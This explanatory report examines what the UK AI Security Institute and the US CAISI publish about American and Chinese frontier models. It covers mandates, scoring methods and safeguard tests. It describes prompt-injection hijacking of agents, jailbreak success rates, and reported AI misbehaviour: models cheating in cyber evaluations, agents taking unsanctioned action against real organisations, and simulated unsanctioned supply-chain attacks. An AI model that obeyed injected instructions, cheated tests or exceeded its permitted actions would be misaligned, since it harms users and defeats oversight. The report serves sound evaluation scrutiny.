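# What the British and American government AI institutes publish about their own side's models and about Chinese ones

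## What are the two institutes, and what were they told to do?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They look mainly for ways a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, and AISI also looks for signs that a model will act against its operators' wishes. Neither is a regulator. Companies choose whether to show them unreleased models, and neither institute can stop a release.

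Both institutes publish only part of what they find. CAISI has published detailed, critical reports on Chinese models, but most of its results on American models are unpublished or appear only in the developers' own documents. AISI often reported on models without naming them, but in 2026 it published unflattering results about named American models.

### How they began and what a test involves

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was the first publicly backed body of its kind, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The US AI Safety Institute was created under the Biden administration, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's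 measurement and standards agency. On April 2, 2024, the two institutes announced a partnership covering joint tests, shared access to models and staff exchanges. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications, includes the partnership and the first joint results, which covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. The institutes tested both models before public release, a practice called pre-deployment testing that needs the developer's cooperation.

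Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. With less money, it will probably publish less about everybody's models, so not every missing report implies a motive.

The cheapest kind of test is a question set, in which a model answers hundreds of questions and software scores the answers. To measure hacking skill, testers let the model work as an agent, taking many steps on its own with software tools. It may get capture-the-flag puzzles, where it has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text, or a cyber range, a mock network that it must attack in stages. To test safeguards, testers look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a dangerous request despite its training to refuse and the filters and classifiers that developers put around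 it (system-level safeguards). In alignment tests, they put a model in a position to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging safety research, and record what it does.

A model's score depends a good deal on how the testers run the test. AISI found in 2026 that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured capability, and even how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff read transcripts, the logs of an agent's steps, to see how a result came about. More seriously, AISI disclosed that year that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

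### The British change of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would gain a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. The team's first subjects would include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. The government dropped two subjects, saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release also gave the work an economic purpose, on the grounds that public confidence in AI speeds its uptake, which brings growth.

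Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change" despite the new name, and the chair, Ian Hogarth, said its "focus from the start has been on security". The publication list mostly supports this. It has no title about bias or free speech between February 2024 and the renaming, and afterwards AISI kept publishing on softer subjects, such as whether chatbots misinform voters. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, interpreted the link with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of frontier AI in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. The press release gives the partnership a narrower purpose, assessing risks, though the partnership does bring the institute closer to the defence establishment.

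Ten days later, in his *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that the new name better reflected the focus on serious risks. His written statement of the same day, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), committed the institute to testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while a closed model runs only on the service of its developer or a licensed host. Kyle's phrase is the closest the British mandate comes to a rule of equal treatment. He promised to share the research with allies, but he did not promise in the February press release to publish it.

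The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its assistant Claude in public services. The government's Sovereign AI unit negotiated the agreement, not the institute, but the British state was becoming a partner of a company whose models its own institute examines.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and public sector AI adoption. In September the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the unit at the centre of government meant to find growth in AI. The institute's mission, as stated on the AI Security Institute page, is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of the public.

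### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration first considered a name that kept the word "safety", as Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on May 29, 2025. The draft press release Axios described left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. At an awards ceremony two days before the Axios report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a place where people could have a model checked, and added, "And we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

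Lutnick announced the final name, without "safety", on June 3. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure, which means it must both examine the industry's products and help the industry.

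The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and gives it six tasks:

1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry with voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
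3. Assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
4. Assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that come from using adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors, which are hidden ways to control or get into a system.
5. Coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
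6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and work for American dominance of international standards.

American models come under the second and third tasks. The fourth, the search for vulnerabilities and covert behaviour, covers only adversaries' systems. It doesn't forbid CAISI to look for faults in American models, and the opening of the June 2025 statement refers to finding "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". But an official could justify a report on a Chinese model's flaws by pointing to a task written for that purpose, and would have to rely on more general language to justify a similar report on an American model. None of the six tasks mentions publication.

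Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the primary role "more or less the same" and listed guidance, voluntary standards, company agreements, evaluations and coordination among the continuing duties. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Both can be right, since the duties FedScoop listed are roughly the first, second and fifth tasks, and Carvao's case is strongest on the other three, which deal with rivals and foreign regulators.

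The White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, gave further instructions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page summarises the plan's three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) and notes that many of its recommendations involve NIST. Two recommendations concern CAISI's evaluations. The one that covers American companies asks CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The one about Chinese frontier models asks it to evaluate them for agreement with Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the evaluations "as appropriate". Another recommendation asks NIST to bring AI into established practice for responding to security incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the ten voluntary practices that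 CAISI wrote in response with two federal security agencies, the NSA and CISA, and that were issued in October 2026.

By then the centre had changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts historical ones. "SI" takes in the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new definition.

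CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, almost certainly between September 29 and October 12. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a general topic page first put up in 2017, had been retitled by September 30, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the centre's new name on October 12. The centre's six tasks stayed almost word for word as Lutnick had issued them, with "SI" replacing "AI". By November, the Associated Press reported, its officials were informally answering to a White House office and it had stopped publishing its research.

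### What "domestic" means in each country

A home developer is one based in the institute's own country. For CAISI these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which are most of the companies at the frontier. AISI in practice has only one, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. Britain's other well-known AI companies, such as the voice company ElevenLabs and the self-driving company Wayve, both mentioned in The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, don't make frontier general-purpose models. AISI's announced partners among the frontier developers are Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

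AISI therefore spends most of its time on foreign products that its own country relies on. The same Straits Times article says that Washington's willingness to cut off foreign access to the best models has fuelled French and German calls to depend less on Silicon Valley. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China while "treading a delicate path". So the two institutes face different pressures. If CAISI published a harsh report on OpenAI, it would hurt a company whose success it has orders to promote, whereas AISI would hurt no British company but might lose early access to the next model or annoy an ally.

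It also follows that AISI's treatment of American models can't show how it treats its own industry. Only its treatment of Google DeepMind could show that, and no title or summary on AISI's publication list up to late October 2026 gives a result for a Gemini model, Google's main series. Some of the reports that cover several models may well contain one.

### How to judge candour

An institute is candid to the extent that it tells the public what it found. Five questions help to judge this, and a report can do well on some and badly on others.

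AISI does not always name the models it tests. Its first technical post, in May 2024, dealt with "leading AI models", while two years later it published "Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities". Aggregated reporting, which gives trends or averages over several models without saying which scored what, can be good science and still not help someone choose between products.

A claim that one model "trails" another is hard to check without methods and numbers. Other testers can try to reproduce AISI's July 2026 estimate that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

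An institute may publish adverse findings, meaning results that reflect badly on the developer, such as weak safeguards or unauthorized behaviour. Or it may choose private remediation, reporting the weakness only to the developer so that it can be fixed. That can be safer, but then outsiders can't tell whether there was a problem.

The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before the company released the full version on December 5, 2024, and they published their joint results thirteen days later, on December 18.

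An institute may report its results in its own words, or the developer may summarise them in its system card, the document on tests and risks that it publishes with a model. Access agreements are voluntary deals that give an institute early or deeper access to models. They usually have confidentiality terms, which can determine which of the two accounts the public gets to read.

The third question needs the most care because a finding can be alarming without being critical. AISI wrote that GPT-5.5 was "one of the strongest models we have tested on our cyber tasks". This is a capability finding, a result about what a model can do. It gives people who worry about hacking reason for concern, but OpenAI could use it in its marketing. No company would advertise AISI's September 2026 finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target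 through software it relies on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

With Chinese models the effect can be the opposite. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. This is mildly good news for anyone afraid of AI-assisted hacking, but commercially it makes Kimi K3 look worse and the American models, which were included only for comparison, look better.

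## What has the US centre published about Chinese models?

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is part of a series that CAISI started in September 2025. The table lists the five main reports. OpenAI made the GPT and gpt-oss models in the table, and Anthropic made Opus and Mythos.

| Published | Chinese models | American models in the comparison | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind in performance, cost, security and adoption |
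| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the leading American ones |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind, but cheaper on most tests |
| July 8, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with an American model from December 2025, with mixed results on security |
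| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (joint report with AISI) | Not named | Well behind in hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

Every report puts the Chinese models behind the best American ones. But the tone softened after the first report, and CAISI changed how it measures the gap.

### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), some public and some private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. NIST's press statement was harsh, starting with its title, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He repeated the warning on social media the next day. Tom's Hardware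 (2025) pointed out that CAISI hadn't tested DeepSeek's new V3.2.

Lutnick also said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The scores, which CAISI reprinted in its next report, support this claim for hacking. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a cyber benchmark, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real faults in published software. GPT-5 scored 63%, Opus 4 67% and V3.1 55%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 and V3.1 were less than a point apart.

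The report's most quoted result is that agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were hijacked 12 times as often as agents running the American frontier models. In agent hijacking, as CAISI defines it, an attacker puts malicious instructions into something an agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent drop its user's task and do harm. CAISI had developed its tests with AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging or banking, and first tried them on agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the DeepSeek tests, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details, all in simulation.

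This kind of test can show how easily a model confuses its user's instructions with a stranger's, which matters to any company that wants to let an agent read its email. It can't show that DeepSeek built its models to betray their users, and it doesn't cover any protection a company might put around the model. The ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because "12 times" could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. Two news reports give some of these rates. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send off two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in another set of tests, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts and the leading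 American model wrote none.

To test jailbreaking, the testers sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak technique. R1-0528 answered 94% of them and the American models answered 8%. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but the test didn't measure whether the answers would have been useful to a criminal. Refusals also matter less when a model's weights are public, because anyone who runs the model can remove them entirely, as CAISI acknowledged in a later report.

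The claim about cost is the weakest of the four. The press statement says that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence is a comparison with one unnamed American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. CAISI compared it with V3.1 on 13 benchmarks, measuring the cost of completing a task, including retries and tool use, rather than the list price. GPT-5 mini was 35% cheaper on average. This can show that a low list price doesn't guarantee a low bill, but not that American models in general are cheaper. In particular, it can't show that the full GPT-5 is cheaper, though the report's claims about performance rest largely on that model's results. CAISI said it had tried to match models of similar performance and acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

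The White House had asked for the political test in its AI Action Plan. CAISI put 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to the models, in English and in Chinese, and looked for inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives in the answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones did. The rates were low, though. Ticong gives 5% of V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on machines of its own choosing, so the slant must come from the model's training, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. The result depends on which narratives the testers chose, and they looked only for those of one government, so the test couldn't show whether American models lean towards Washington's positions.

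The hijacking figure was still being cited in June 2026, when CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The figure is for R1-0528, which was an old model by then, and CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published a month earlier, has no results on hijacking. CNAS also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of every advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, which would leave CAISI little time for anything beyond question sets.

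### A calmer report on Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later, with a neutral title and no quotation from Lutnick. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but said it was still behind the leading American models and "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits the Cybench results, where the two models tied at 40%, better than those on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

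CAISI now asked its political questions in four languages and reported the share of Communist Party talking points with which a model agreed. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, much the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, but with 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned that these results can't be compared with the September ones because it had enlarged the set of questions. It also reported that few people were using the model, which a month after release had a tenth of the downloads DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

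In the table, Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight benchmarks. The summary describes this only as an improvement on the previous best among open-weight models and doesn't mention that OpenAI's model had lost.

### How CAISI turns many tests into one score

In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined its benchmarks into a single score, using a method based on item response theory. Examiners use this theory when pupils have answered questions of different difficulty and they want to rank both the pupils and the questions. CAISI treats the models as pupils. It assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and that the chance of the model solving the task is

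p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-in-two chance of solving it. CAISI estimates both numbers by finding the values that best fit all the passes and failures of 35 models across 16 benchmarks. Because every task has its own difficulty, the method can compare models that took different sets of tests.

The results are easiest to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI scales ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. A 200-point lead therefore means about three times the odds, and an 800-point lead means a hundred times.

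GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). CAISI's margin of error was 28 points on each score, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

GPT-5.5's fourteenfold advantage in odds translates into a much smaller advantage in success rate. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time, and if V4 Pro already succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 has little room to do better. The models' average scores on whole benchmarks are closer still, because many tasks are very easy or very hard for both. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, which is about 2.2 times the score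 and about five times the odds.

CAISI also expresses the gap in months, by finding the American model with a similar score and checking when it came out. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Any such summary is limited because it gives each model a single overall level of ability. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each solved 96% of the problems from one university's mathematics competition, but V4 Pro solved fewer than half as many hacking puzzles as GPT-5.5. The separate results would be more useful to a buyer who wants help with mathematics, or to one who wants to test a network's defences.

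### Credit for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's estimate was lower, but its report reversed the first report's finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

This time CAISI explained how it had chosen the American model. It excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. Excluding the more expensive American models if anything favours the American side, yet DeepSeek was still cheaper on most tests. This may be because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only about a fifth as much for input its system had already stored, and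 an agent rereads much of the same text at every step. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved, and it omits two benchmarks, one of them because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 but gives the company's market value as of July 17, so someone edited it after its stated date. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, from about six months earlier (December 2025), and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, from about four months earlier (February 2026). Z.ai had claimed that the model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reported this claim alongside its own finding that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software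 benchmark that CAISI had built.

GLM-5.2's security results are the best that a Chinese model has had from CAISI. In the hijacking test, testers tried 31 publicly known attacks and measured each model against the one that worked best on it in each kind of situation, as a determined attacker would. The malicious instructions came by email, calendar entry or document, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, which may be why CAISI described the model as "probably" more robust.

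GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused the same sort of work when it was acting as an agent and no bad intention was stated. The ten agent tasks came from ExploitBench, in which a model gets a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

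### The joint report on Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot AI launched it, before the company had released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that they could run only a few tests because of how the model was then hosted. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, the figure Shen (2026) led with in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The American models achieved it in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

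The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it there and given it a way in. They added that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

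Most of the report's wording stresses how far Kimi K3 was behind. The finding about small networks may matter more to someone who owns one, since a criminal doesn't need the best model in the world. CNAS had made a similar argument in June, when it urged the government to judge Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. The Kimi K3 report covers what the model can do, including that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, but the first line is a comparison with American models.

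CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The article also reports that Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment.

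### What critics object to

*Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), the most detailed criticism of the V4 Pro report, argued that three benchmarks produced most of the gap. The scores support this. V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, but no more than seven behind on any of the other six. Each of the three has a drawback. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with its statistical model. PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is CAISI's own and isn't public. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, CAISI averaged the results differently from the official ranking. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, and if that weighting applies to the nine benchmarks it ran on V4 Pro, the three disputed ones make up half of the total weight.

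CAISI had disclosed all this in the report. It had also committed to the set of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it couldn't have used those results to pick tests that made DeepSeek look bad. That doesn't settle whether the set was fair, and one of the report's charts picks out the benchmarks on which V4 Pro is behind and contrasts them with the ones DeepSeek chose to report. The main table gives all nine scores, however. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's recommended prompt in the mathematics tests, and the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower without it.

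There is a good reason to keep tests private. The answers to a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data, and a high score then reflects memory as much as skill. But nobody outside CAISI can check the results of a private test. In May CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help, though in July it still listed the benchmark as non-public.

Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI runs its agents in plain software, with a fixed budget for each task. Developers train models to work inside more elaborate coding tools, so a model may do worse without them than its users would expect. This could lower the scores of American models as well as Chinese ones. Brand thinks open models are close to the best closed ones, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

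Other measurements give a somewhat smaller gap. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a similar statistical method on different benchmarks, and its index has put the gap between three and seven months since DeepSeek R1. AISI's estimate for V4 Pro itself, also reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, is four to seven months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* concluded from CAISI's chart that the gap was widening, contrasted this with an index by the firm Artificial Analysis in which the gap held steady, and remarked that the centre "likely has its own political agenda". In the text of its report, CAISI claims only that the American lead tends to be about eight months, not that it is widening. Two months later, CAISI published results for GLM-5.2 that implied a lead of about six months, which it probably would not have done if it were determined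 to exaggerate the lead.

Lutnick's presentation is more open to criticism. His statement drew a conclusion about all foreign AI from tests of one company's models, and its wording spread with the findings. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself. Axios quoted the reaction that Chinese models in general "are easier to subvert". CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are evidence against that generalisation, since the best publicly known hijacking attacks all failed on it. But the measured differences between DeepSeek's models and the American ones were so large that a less partisan press statement would have had to report them too.

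### What the reports disclose about American models

These reports include American models only for comparison with the Chinese ones, but the first four name the American models, and CAISI gives their scores test by test. In the table for GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores 57.2% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scores 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scores 38.1%, all with their system-level safeguards switched off. GLM-5.2 scores 97.8% on one of the mathematics tests, higher than both Anthropic models, which score 95.0% and 95.7%.

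These are nearly all capability findings. Results that might count against the American models tend to be reported for the group. In the DeepSeek press statement, "U.S. reference models" answered 8% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 94% for DeepSeek. The 8% figure still means that products from OpenAI or Anthropic answered about one openly malicious request in twelve. Ticong gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models without matching the figures to products. The written findings on GLM-5.2 likewise compare its answers on biology with those of "tested US models" taken together. This is a natural way to write, since CAISI's purpose was to assess the Chinese model, but customers of the American companies cannot tell which of those companies' products had the weaker safeguards.

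The report on Kimi K3 goes further and leaves out the US models' names even in its capability results. It gives averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and mentions four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones, the best two succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. The earlier table doesn't help identify them, because its highest ExploitBench score, Mythos Preview's 57.2%, is well below the new average of 76.2%. The set-up may have changed a little between the two reports, as GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second, but that would hardly explain the rest of the gap. At least one of the unnamed models was therefore probably better at cyberattacks than any in the July 8 table, and the two institutes gave no reason for leaving out its name.

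## How do findings on American models reach the public?

In late 2024, when both were still called safety institutes, AISI and CAISI jointly published two full reports on named American models, one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. CAISI doesn't appear to have published another such report since. Its later findings on American models have reached the public as comparison scores in the reports on Chinese models, in a few research posts, and through the developers.

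### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024. They published the results four weeks after the release, in a technical report and a short summary, US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. (The American centre, now CAISI, was then called US AISI.) Each institute ran its own tests, on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They compared the model with its previous version and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

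The capability findings were mostly unremarkable. The American institute tested the model on 40 hacking puzzles from Cybench, and it solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. The British institute, AISI, used 47 puzzles it had chosen itself. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", the model solved 36%, against 29% for the best comparison model. In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most kinds of multiple-choice research question, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the American institute gave it bioinformatics software. AISI withheld its own biology findings.

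The safeguards results were much worse for Anthropic. The British team had already built a jailbreak against the previous version of the model, using a publicly known technique, and it tried the same text unchanged on the new one. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the new model complied with 77.8% of requests from a public collection of harmful questions on the first attempt. When the testers made five attempts at each question, it complied at least once with 97.8% of them. Some jailbreaks get an answer only by making the model less competent, so the team also ran theirs on difficult but harmless science questions, where the model's score fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. A simple template aimed at agents raised the model's compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

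The American team graded the answers to harmful requests for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest grade. With each of the four jailbreaks the team tried, at least half got a 4 or a 5. AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors from extracting responses to malicious queries". Both institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. They left out the details of the attacks.

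These rates aren't far below the 94% that CAISI reported a year later for DeepSeek's R1-0528, compared with 8% for the American models. We can't use the figures to judge which company protected its model better, because AISI had developed its jailbreak on Claude's predecessor, while CAISI used a common technique on DeepSeek. But they show that a safeguards score depends heavily on the effort put into the attack, and that an American model can look nearly as weak as a Chinese one if testers put more work into attacking it.

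The institutes called the findings preliminary and wrote that nobody should take them as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had limited time and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the model could probably do more than they measured. They had also tuned their agents to work well with Claude. That was a sensible way to find out how dangerous Claude might be, but it made the comparison with OpenAI's models unfair, and the institutes warned that their report could not provide "a reliable comparison of capabilities".

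Ten months later, comparisons of this kind were the main findings of the DeepSeek report. CAISI had improved its methods by then, for instance by taking cost into account, which it had not attempted in the 2024 report. Even so, its officials had treated a ranking as an aid to interpretation when reporting on American models, whereas Lutnick built his press statement about Chinese models on one.

### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

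The second report followed the same plan, except that neither institute tested o1's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained in the technical report that their version of o1 lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. They probably skipped the safeguard tests for this reason, as a jailbreak test would have measured an unfinished product. Their version also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, and the testers had to adapt their agents to help it recover from errors.

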